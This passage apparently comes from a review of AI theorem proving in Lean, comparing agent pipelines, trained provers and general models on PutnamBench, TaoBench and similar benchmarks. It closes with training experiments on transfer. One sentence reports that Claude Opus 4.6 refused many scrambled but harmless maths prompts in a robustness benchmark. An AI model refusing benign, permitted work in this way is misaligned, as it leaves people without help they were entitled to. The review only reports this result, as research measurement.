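| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86 | 184 attempts, with revision |
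| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | about 1,840 attempts |
| November 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 of 660 | $100 limit, $23 on average |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | about 10 days on one H20 processor |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 | $300 limit, $54 on average |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 | $1,000 limit, $68 on average |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 | a further $500 for the last few, $74 on average |

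Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, which collects published results, lists the first three scores. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* lists the score for Seed-Prover 1.5, a trained prover. With only ten tool calls per problem, the general model GPT-5 did worse than the trained provers of its time, reportedly solving 28 problems.

Aleph Prover is a commercial system that builds a proof from smaller lemmas, about 18 on average. Logical Intelligence reports the first run in *aleph prover* (2025) and the second in *Aleph prover* (2025). The company then raised the spending limit for the problems still unsolved (*Aleph prover*, 2026). The averages are per solved problem. Part of the final score came from repairing the benchmark. The system found 28 Lean statements that didn't match the English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all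 28 corrections (*Aleph prover*, August 2026 edition).

Logical Intelligence paired Aleph with GPT-5.2, a general model, for the run that reached 668. The company also says it fine-tuned Aleph for proving properties of code, so the score doesn't show what GPT-5.2 could do in an ordinary loop. According to *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026), five systems had reported solving all 672 problems by 30 September 2026. One of them runs on the open-weight DeepSeek V4.

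### A minimal agent

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of these pipelines matter. In their agent, AxProverBase, a general model writes a complete proof, Lean compiles it, and a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged. If the proof fails, the agent stores lessons from the attempt and the model writes another, for up to 50 rounds.

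They added one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Allowing up to 50 independent attempts helped little on the harder problems. Showing the model its last failed proof and Lean's errors helped most, followed by giving it a longer memory. Letting it search Lean's library helped less than either. The best form of memory was a short set of notes kept by the model, which led to 7% more proofs than keeping the last five attempts in full, at a 20% lower total cost.

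### How h1 works

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, took the same idea further at Meta. Their pipeline, h1, runs a general model in a loop:

1. **Edit.** The model receives a file containing the theorem and changes a small part of it at a time.
2. **Compile.** Lean checks the file after every edit and returns the errors and the goals still to prove. The model can also search the library, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof separately.
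3. **Submit.** The model submits the file when it believes the proof is complete. If it reaches a limit on the number of turns, often 50, it has to submit what it has. A separate checker confirms that the file proves the original statement without placeholders or new assumptions.
4. **Reflect.** If the checker rejects the file, another call to a language model condenses the transcript into notes on what Lean has accepted, what failed and which lemmas were useful.
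5. **Continue.** The model starts again with the notes, the current file and the checker's feedback. The loop ends when a proof passes or the money runs out.

The model may plan or split the theorem into lemmas, but the loop doesn't require it to do either. An attempt can last a very long time, and one successful attempt took 1,123 rounds of reflection. The costs below use list prices for tokens and include failures.

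| Model in h1 | Solved of 672 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reflection | 554 | $1.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 |
| GPT-5.5, eight more attempts at the last two | 672 | $17.86 |

Reflection raised DeepSeek's score and nearly halved its cost. Solving the last two problems almost doubled GPT-5.5's average cost, and the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the Lean statement of one of them in the meantime.

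Solutions to old Putnam problems are public, so these models may have been trained on many of them in English. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 competition in h1 for $565. Moalla and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 for that test because it predates the problems or their solutions.

### The bitter lesson, applied to pipelines

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which improve with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Moalla and colleagues apply this argument to pipelines. A designer who makes a model write a plan, split it into lemmas and hand them to separate agents is building in knowledge of how to prove theorems. If the argument holds, a good model with a larger budget will do as well as the pipeline when it chooses its own steps.

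They tested this by comparing h1 with specialised workflows that used the same model, or nearly the same.

| Model | Test | Specialised workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | PutnamBench | Goedel-Architect, one attempt: 75.6% at $0.44 | 75.6% at $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | PutnamBench | Goedel-Architect, four attempts: 597 solved at $1.47 | 598 solved at $1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five open Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% at $317 | 82.5% at $121 |
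| Claude Opus 4.7 | FormalQualBench, 23 theorems | MerLean: 10 solved at $118 | 9 solved at $44 |

Goedel-Architect builds a graph of lemmas, gives each lemma to a separate agent and revises the graph up to 16 times. With one attempt, it matches h1. The run with four attempts also started from proofs in ordinary language, and Moalla and colleagues label its model "Flash/Pro" in their cost table, so it probably also used the more expensive DeepSeek V4 Pro. These differences make the comparison inexact, in Goedel-Architect's favour.

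AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of proof sketches and also calls AlphaProof, a trained prover. The test used six problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the result in the table leaves out one, Erdős 125, because all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts. AlphaProof Nexus solved that problem in half of its attempts. Over all six problems it leads h1 by 71.7% to 68.8%, which I would call a draw on success rate. The costs for both systems count only the searches that succeeded, and those for AlphaProof Nexus exclude AlphaProof.

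MerLean's extra theorem, which is about groups, is the clearest case for a designed workflow. MerLean split the theorem into 32 parts and proved it in a little over three hours. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed 11 times, after 255 hours and $6,000. But h1 proved the theorem with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With that model, it proved 14 of the 23 theorems at $26 per success.

The developers of Numina Fuse, a tool for translating research mathematics into Lean, describe a similar experience. They began in early 2026 with a single agent that had Lean tools, then built a fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving agents. As models improved, they let the main agent decide what to do next and removed the parts that existed only to keep tasks short. One researcher then finished their largest project, a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, by directing general coding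 agents outside the tool. Asher and colleagues say they measured the effects of almost none of these design changes, so the evidence is their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

### A good connection to Lean

A simple loop can still perform poorly. Moalla and colleagues ran AxProverBase and h1 with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 of the 100 problems that Requena and colleagues had used, and h1 solved 69.

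Much of the difference comes from how the model works with Lean. AxProverBase allows one round of tool calls and then has the model rewrite the whole proof, while h1 lets it make a small change and see the result at once. This also affects the price, because a model that continues in the same context can reread earlier text from a cache for about a tenth of the price of new input and a hundredth of the price of output. Output made up 89% of AxProverBase's cost of $17.39 per problem and 34% of h1's $9.00.

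Some of the gap comes from a mundane error in importing libraries. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, Lean stopped at an invalid import, which h1 prevents by loading the whole library in advance. Fixing that error alone might have improved AxProverBase's results a good deal.

The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the loop. All three rows use Claude Opus 4.8. FATE-X is a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

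| Pipeline | 100 PutnamBench problems | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its own tools | 81 | 63 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 95 | 73 |
| h1 | 99 | 83 |

With the prompt and Lean tools, the model solves ten more FATE-X problems, and with the rest of h1 it solves another ten. In Claude Code the model can stop without a valid proof, but in h1 a rejected proof always starts another round.

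Having some way to look things up and test ideas matters more than which tools the model has. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 problems with its search and testing tools and 49 without them, but any one search tool was enough to recover most of the loss. The timing of reflection also mattered. The model solved 50 problems when it reflected after every turn, 72 after ten turns and 60 after 200.

h1 contains plenty of human design, though its designers left the choice of how to prove the theorem to the model. Its prompt runs to several pages and includes an instruction not to give up because a problem is famous or open. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with the long prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, at $150 per attempt.

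### Two pipelines with more structure

The pipeline in *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) does prescribe decomposition. It first has Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt a direct proof and revise it. If this fails, the model proposes lemmas and writes a Lean proof that assumes them. Another model call rejects decompositions that don't make the problem easier. LEAP stores every lemma in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one approach is available to all the others.

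They tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems, half labelled Basic and half Advanced. With two runs per problem, it solved 83.3% of the Basic set and 56.7% of the Advanced set. Without the shared graph, these rates fell to 73.3% and 40.0%, a loss of three Basic problems and five Advanced ones.

Kung and colleagues also gave a trained prover and a generalist the same feedback on the 30 Basic problems.

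| Problems solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| With 128 separate attempts | 6 | 3 |
| With one attempt and up to 20 revisions | 11 | 2 |

Gemini solved nearly twice as many problems with far fewer tries, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved one fewer. Lin and colleagues trained their provers to use error messages, but they report results for only a few rounds of revision. Over twenty rounds, a model has to read errors, keep track of a long history and change approach, and a generalist has had much more training at this. The numbers for the trained prover are small, so the safest conclusion is that it had no visible gain.

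*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison with one model. Its pipeline keeps a varied collection of unfinished proofs and scores each by how much of it Lean has accepted. If a theorem depends on four lemmas and three have proofs, the score is 0.75. The pipeline works more often on higher-scoring proofs and saves every proved lemma for use on later theorems. The table gives the percentage solved on a subset of PutnamBench and the average over that subset and two other benchmarks.

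| Model | Pipeline | PutnamBench subset | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none, 16 attempts | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | none, 16 attempts | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | none, 16 attempts | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | none, 16 attempts | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | none, 16 attempts | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ReAct, a plain tool loop | 35.0 | 25.7 |
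| Claude Opus 4.8 | Aristotle | 45.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AxProver | 54.3 | 37.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hilbert | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | LEAP | 64.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ProofEvolve | 71.2 | 57.8 |

Without tools, the general models of 2026 do about as badly as the trained provers of 2025, so a year of progress in general models can't by itself explain why systems built on them now solve nearly all of PutnamBench. The Claude model that solved nothing in 16 attempts without tools solved 35% of the subset in a plain loop and 71% in ProofEvolve.

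The six pipelines had matched budgets, but Ye and colleagues ran their rivals' systems themselves, and some of those scores look low. LEAP solved 36.7% of their olympiad problems. Kung and colleagues report 70% for LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro on what appear to be the same 60 problems, which is also more than ProofEvolve's 53.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35% in Ye and colleagues' plain loop, while Moalla and colleagues report that it solved 81 of 100 problems in Claude Code. The problem sets and budgets differ, so neither comparison is fair, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that Ye and colleagues' budgets were fairly tight, and more structure may help most when money is short.

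### Pipeline or general capability

One reading of these results is that the pipeline matters most. Changing only the pipeline raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by up to 71 points, and a better loop let Gemini 3 Flash solve 51 more problems out of 100. The other reading is that general capability matters most once the pipeline is adequate. On that view, the pipeline means the model no longer has to write a long formal proof without seeing any errors, and the results then depend on how capable the model is.

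I think the matched-model results favour the second reading, with a demanding standard for "adequate". The largest gains come from feedback and from continuing after a failure, which every serious pipeline now provides. Prescribed planning and decomposition gave no consistent further advantage over h1 with the same model. Changing the model helped more on the hardest tests. On FormalQualBench, MerLean's workflow proved one more theorem than h1, while replacing Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol inside h1 added five. The feedback experiment also suggests that the model matters, since the loop that nearly doubled Gemini's score did not improve the score of the trained prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

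The two effects also can't be cleanly separated, as the OpenScholar grid showed for a different task. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but higher in h1 at a matched budget, so a ranking of models from one pipeline may not hold in another.

ProofEvolve is the main remaining evidence to the contrary. Moalla and colleagues did not include it or LEAP among their baselines, and running both against their own system with the same model and budget would be the most useful next experiment. The only available comparison is rough. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in 822 minutes, and h1 solved them in 608. The computers and perhaps the Lean statements differed, but LEAP's extra structure had no obvious benefit there.

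The results are fairly bleak for small specialists. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts at each, while an open-weight generalist with good tools solved 598 for about a dollar each. The comparison lacks a test of a small trained prover inside a loop as good as h1.

### Where trained provers still help

Hilbert gives a trained prover a narrower task. A general model first writes a proof in ordinary language and a Lean sketch that leaves the steps unproved. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then tries to prove each step, and if it fails on one, the general model splits that step into smaller ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert solved 462 problems, compared with 86 for the prover alone.

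The general model seems to matter a great deal even here. Wizwand lists only 88 problems solved for Hilbert when gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight generalist, replaces Gemini. The two runs may have had different budgets, so the comparison suggests the general model's importance but doesn't isolate its effect. The 462 solved with Gemini also took a lot of computation. Moalla and colleagues cite an estimate of about $244 per problem for a single attempt. Requena and colleagues give a single-attempt success rate of 45.9%, while Moalla and colleagues cite 55.9% from the Hilbert paper's appendix.

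By 2026 a better general model could also do the prover's work. Kung and colleagues reran Hilbert with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, allowing up to seven days per run. Hilbert solved 36.6% of their Basic problems, while the version of LEAP without the shared graph, which used Gemini alone, solved 73.3%. Kung and colleagues still think a hybrid in which a general model plans and a trained prover fills in steps could work well, but they did not test one of their own.

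Cost is the better argument for a trained prover. Moalla and colleagues put Leanstral 1.5, a model that Mistral trained for Lean, into h1 and found it the cheapest choice for solving up to 72 of the 100 PutnamBench problems. Going from 72 to 99 required Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leanstral's price is an estimate based on a similar Mistral model.

Cheap general models can also fill this role, though. Asher and colleagues gave seven general models 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects, with one attempt at each and a limit of 30 minutes. Each model solved between 45 and 52. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49 at 53 cents per solved lemma, Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 at 8 cents, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 47 at 4 cents. Numina Fuse therefore uses an expensive model to direct the work and a cheap general model to write the proofs, whereas Hilbert used a trained prover to write them.

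## Testing specialists on the same problems in unfamiliar form

Nearly all the Lean scores so far come from problems stated with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, which the provers' training data also uses. Mathematicians and programmers often need proofs about their own definitions, so a prover that depends on Mathlib's way of stating things would be less useful than its scores suggest.

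### How a paired test works

A paired test states every problem in two forms, one familiar to the model and one unfamiliar, and runs the same model on both. The result is usually given as

relative drop = (familiar score − unfamiliar score) ÷ familiar score.

A model that solves 80 problems in the familiar form and 60 in the unfamiliar form has a drop of 25%. If the two forms are equally hard, the drop measures a failure of transfer. A low score on a fresh set of problems is less clear evidence, because the new problems might just be harder. Orchestrator-8B's losses with unfamiliar tools measure the same kind of failure, since the questions stayed the same.

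It is hard to rewrite problems without changing their difficulty. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark rewrites grade-school word problems with different details, and models tend to score lower on the rewritten versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined eight models and found that the rewritten problems contained larger numbers. Four of the models tended to score lower on problems with larger numbers. After a correction for number size, three of those four no longer did significantly worse on the rewritten problems.

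Comparing how far different models' scores drop on the unfamiliar form is safer than interpreting one model's drop alone. If that form is harder for every model, all the scores will fall, but a specialist whose score falls much further than a generalist's has probably transferred less of what it learned.

### One textbook, two sets of definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to Lean provers. Terence Tao's Lean version of his undergraduate textbook *Analysis I* builds many basic objects from scratch instead of taking them from Mathlib. The benchmark has 150 exercises from this version, each stated once with Tao's definitions and once with Mathlib's.

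One exercise, backwards induction, is to prove that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every m ≤ n. Tao's form defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, defines addition recursively, and defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a. Mathlib's form uses the library's own natural numbers, which already have lemmas about order and addition. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib form in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's form in none.

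To prepare Tao's form, an AI agent copied the definitions each exercise needs from the textbook's code and checked that the result compiled. To prepare the Mathlib form, GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise and used Lean's error messages to fix mistakes. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the two statements were equivalent, and the pipeline started again if they were not. This check rejected 154 candidates, about twice the number of compilation errors.

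Three people with experience of Lean and a comparable analysis course then checked the pairs. They judged 108 fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, with the same purpose and proof strategy but a small difference in meaning forced by the definitions. They corrected the other 11. Elsewhere Taylor and colleagues report 33 corrected translations, perhaps because GPT-5 Pro made a further pass over the data. The three agreed well on the 30 pairs they all checked.

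### The 8B prover loses nearly half its score

| | Attempts | Mathlib form | Tao's form | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 106 | 56 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 109 | 74 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 104 | 62 | 40% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 75 | 33 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 97 | 78 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 91 | 69 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 105 | 71 | 32% |

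The first four models are trained provers and the last three are generalists from late 2025. The 8B Goedel prover solves nine more problems than GPT-5.1 in the familiar form but 22 fewer in the unfamiliar form. The abstract reports the provers' average drop as about 26%, meaning 26 percentage points. Relative to their original scores, the average drop is about 41%.

Model size makes a much bigger difference when the problems are in unfamiliar form. The 32B Goedel prover solves three more problems than the 8B with Mathlib's definitions, but 18 more with Tao's. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, loses the same share of its score as the 32B prover, so being a generalist doesn't guarantee a small drop.

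The provers had 16 times as many attempts as the generalists. On the Mathlib form, the extra attempts help the 8B, so its lead over GPT-5.1 might disappear if each had eight attempts. On Tao's form, GPT-5.1 wins despite this disadvantage, so an equal number of attempts would probably widen its lead. The reversal is therefore better evidence of GPT-5.1's strength on the unfamiliar form than of the 8B's strength on the familiar one. Giving the 8B more attempts is still fairly reasonable in practice, because each one takes little compute.

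The number of attempts has a less predictable effect on the relative drops. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem, a theorem about limits, in Tao's form in two of 128 attempts. Eight of those attempts picked at random would include a success only 12% of the time. If many of the provers' successes on Tao's form were this rare, allowing fewer attempts would make their relative drops larger. But allowing more attempts would also make the drops larger if the extra attempts succeeded only on the Mathlib form.

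The squeeze theorem also shows that the unfamiliar form is not always harder. The same prover failed all 128 attempts at the Mathlib form, which states limits with an abstract tool called filters. Tao's form uses the ordinary definition with ε and δ, which gives the prover explicit inequalities to work with.

### Token limits and Lean versions

Taylor and colleagues limited the provers' reasoning to 8,192 tokens. Lin and colleagues allowed the 8B prover 30,000 tokens, or 40,000 with revision, and *EconProver* measured an average of about 12,300 tokens on MiniF2F. The limit must have cut off many attempts, and it would lower scores more on Tao's form if proofs there are longer. But it can't explain the whole drop in scores, because DeepSeek's 7B prover also ran in a mode without written-out reasoning, where the limit should matter much less, and its score still fell by 30%, from 82 to 57.

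The difference in Lean versions may also have lowered the scores. Tao's exercises need Lean 4.23 or later, while Lin and colleagues tested their provers with Lean 4.9. Names and tactics change between versions, so a proof written for an older one may no longer compile. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) found that moving from Mathlib 4.9 to 4.19 reduced the 32B prover's score on MiniF2F from 90% to 80%, and on PutnamBench from 86 problems to 75. A smaller version change can matter less. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) checked another small prover's proofs in Lean 4.9 and 4.15 and found the same verdict for 98.9% of them.

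Thirty-five of the 150 exercises need no new definitions even in Tao's version, so they serve as a control. On these, the models averaged 67% in Tao's form and 68% in Mathlib's. A problem with Lean versions or the test set-up alone would probably have produced a gap on these exercises too.

### New definitions and missing lemmas

The gap grows with the number of new definitions. On exercises with five to nine, it averages more than 40 points. Of the 34 exercises with ten or more, the models solve about 18 (53%) in the Mathlib form and about two (6%) in Tao's.

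Most of the 8B model's loss also comes from a single chapter, on set theory, which supplies 64 of the exercises. Tao's sets differ a great deal from Mathlib's.

| Exercises solved | Set theory, Mathlib form | Set theory, Tao's form | Other chapters, Mathlib form | Other chapters, Tao's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 52 | 15 | 54 | 41 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 52 | 25 | 57 | 49 |
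| GPT-5.1 | 51 | 41 | 46 | 37 |

In Tao's form, GPT-5.1 solves 26 more set theory exercises than the 8B but four fewer in the other chapters. Outside set theory, the relative drops are similar, at 24% for the 8B and 20% for GPT-5.1. The headline reversal therefore comes from set theory, and a textbook with a different mix of chapters could have produced a different ranking. The other chapters also contain hard exercises. Neither GPT-5.1 nor any of the provers solved any of the eight exercises about natural numbers and series in Tao's form.

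To test whether the provers use the definitions, Taylor and colleagues removed them from the prompt. The 8B then solved 41 problems in Tao's form, down from 56, and the 32B solved 46, down from 74. Many of the exercises the provers still solved needed no new definitions, or only ones that resembled Mathlib's. Every prover did better with the definitions than without them, although Taylor and colleagues conclude that local definitions can be harmful. The definitions helped the 32B more than the 8B, so the larger model seems to make better use of unfamiliar material.

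Besides a missing definition, a prover working on Tao's form can face missing lemmas. The agent collected only what an exercise needs to compile, which leaves out many lemmas that a reader of the textbook would already have proved. A prover working on the Mathlib form can use the whole library. In Tao's form of backwards induction, a prover first has to prove basic facts about order and addition, so this form takes more work even though the two mean the same thing.

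*TheoremBench* (2026) suggests that having the relevant earlier results matters. It takes theorems from structured Lean developments and adds those results to each statement as assumptions. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B both solved substantially more theorems with the added assumptions. TaoAnalysisBench, a larger dataset on Hugging Face, could be used to measure the effect directly. It has 593 of Tao's exercises in three forms, one of which makes about 1,500 textbook lemmas available to Lean's search tactics. If Goedel-Prover-V2-8B recovered most of its losses on that form, missing lemmas would be the main cause of those losses.

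The specialist DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had no statistically significant loss of accuracy when only the names in a set of problems were changed. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms, and replaced the names of definitions and theorems with increasingly random strings. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also had no statistically significant loss, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate. All five models took longer to answer.

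Li's prompts included the theorems already proved at each point, so the models had the supporting lemmas that TaoBench often leaves out. The two tests' results are compatible if provers can cope with strange names but struggle to rebuild a theory from its definitions. The results might also differ because Li's scrambled theorems keep the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise, or because Li reached the prover through an API and so probably tested the 671B version. Li also warns that the findings may not apply to mid-sized open models.

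### Geometry and software proofs

*MechGeo* tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on 231 plane geometry statements in August 2026, and the model proved none of them. A pipeline using Claude Opus 4.8 had translated 200 of the statements from ordinary language, and the other 31 came from PutnamBench. For each statement, the model received only the formal version and made 32 separate attempts in Lean 4.27, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

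In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol with MechGeo's tools found Lean-checked counterexamples to 45 of the 200 translated statements, usually because the translation had left out a condition such as three points not lying on one line. But the same run proved 175 of the 231 statements, so the 8B had at least 175 true statements to work on. A prover able to solve 2% of such statements would have only about a 3% chance of solving none of the 175.

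The score shows that the 8B, used in this way, is close to useless for this kind of geometry. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the problems have no familiar form for comparison and the rival systems had two hours per problem and access to Lean. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MechGeo's prover solved 73 statements with its full set of algebra tools and 19 without them. A plain generalist may do no better than the 8B, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B both scored zero on 14 other geometry problems.

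Software verification is full of project-specific definitions. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean projects. With the relevant definitions and lemma statements in the prompt, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 5.6%, GPT-5.2 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 31.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 41.0%. Each model had eight attempts, but the generalists also had up to three rounds of repair after each failure. The gap between the 32B prover and GPT-5.2 is therefore hard to interpret, though repair alone is unlikely to account for Gemini's lead.

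Specialised systems sometimes do well here. On a simpler set of 100 tasks, Aristotle, a commercial prover with its own feedback loop, solved 69% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 65%. Both could use all the earlier lemmas from the same file.

### Competition problems with new numbers

Outside theorem proving, *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) tested models, including several 7B models trained for mathematics, on original and altered versions of the same problems. It replaced fixed numbers in problems from the 2023 AMC with variables and generated up to five versions of each. For example, one problem asks for the area of a region defined with the number 1. In the altered versions, a variable *a* replaces the 1, and the correct answer changes with *a*.

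The scores below are percentages. The middle column is the average over the versions, and the last column counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it.

| | Original problems | Average over versions | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
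| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | at least 96.4 | 96.4 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score in the last column, which drops by an average of 47.9% for the six 7B models they tested. That figure greatly overstates the effect of new numbers, because the strict score requires a model to solve every version of a problem. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of five versions solves all five only 33% of the time, even if the new numbers make the problem no harder. The average over versions is the fair comparison with the original score, and it drops by about 15% for the same six models.

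The drops also vary widely among these small models. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Light-R1-7B-DS lose about 3%, which is within the noise and similar to the largest drop DeepSeek-R1-0528 could have had. Specialised training evidently doesn't have to make a small model dependent on particular numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, loses 38%. Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete many older competition problems from memory, so memorisation may explain part of its drop.

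Changing the text itself can be more damaging. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) reversed words in AIME problems, interleaved two problems or wrote the text in a zigzag grid, and told the models how to undo the change. The open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. The models had to unscramble the text as well as solve the problems, and answers that ran past the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, so the drops reflect both weak decoding and weak mathematics.

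### Would a little retraining close the gap?

A paired test measures a model without further training. The 8B prover's drop on Tao's definitions could reflect a lasting limit of small models, or it could disappear after training on a few hundred proofs that use those definitions. If training removes the drop, a team with a large, stable codebase could retrain a small prover for it once, but a mathematician who invents new definitions every week would still need a model that can use them straight from the prompt.

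A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two cases. Researchers could fine-tune the 8B on proofs from some chapters of Tao's book, test it on exercises from the others, and check that its score on the Mathlib form did not fall. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their extraction pipeline could produce this kind of training data. Improvement on the held-out chapters would show that the model had learned to work with new definitions in general. If it improved only on the trained chapters, that would mean every new theory needs its own round of training.

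## Training experiments on transfer between tasks

The paired tests used finished provers that differ in size, data and training, so they can't show what makes one transfer better than another. A training experiment starts from one base model, trains copies of it in different ways and tests each copy on other tasks. Many of these experiments examine a popular rule that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), Chu and colleagues proposed the rule in 2025 after experiments with an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Reinforcement learning also did better in that paper's own study of legal translation.

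### From maths to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first surveyed more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. They used four benchmarks in each of three groups: maths, other reasoning (such as code, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each benchmark they calculated a relative gain,

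(score after training − score before) ÷ score before,

and averaged it over the group. Their transferability index is then

100 × average gain in the other group ÷ average gain in maths.

An index of 50 means a model gained half as much elsewhere as in maths, and a negative index means it got worse elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning had higher indices across model sizes and families. Fine-tuned models often had negative indices on the non-reasoning tasks.

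The surveyed models also differed in their data, so Huan and colleagues trained their own models from Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths examples. They used correct solutions by Qwen3-32B for supervised fine-tuning and rewarded correct answers in reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores.

| | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
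| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average give 51.0.

The middle column depends mostly on one planning benchmark, ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. On the other three benchmarks, fine-tuning added 0.9 points on average and reinforcement learning added 9.5. The index obscures this difference because it counts a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 as a gain of 511%. The paper gives an index of 69 for fine-tuning and 80 for reinforcement learning, but recalculating from its printed scores gives about 86 and 84. The raw scores are a better guide, and they favour reinforcement learning.

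Lost knowledge can't fully explain the fall to 21.1 on non-reasoning tasks. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text contains false information, so guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, most likely because it often failed to answer in the format required for scoring.

Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, may have measured a similar effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning examples. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 36% to 66%, while its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, fell from 83% to 58%. They allowed 32,768 tokens per answer on LiveCodeBench but only 1,024 on HumanEval, which left little room for a model that had learned to reason at length.

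Huan and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. They recorded the numbers each layer computes, reduced them to their two main directions of variation, and measured how far the average moved during training.

| Distance moved | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

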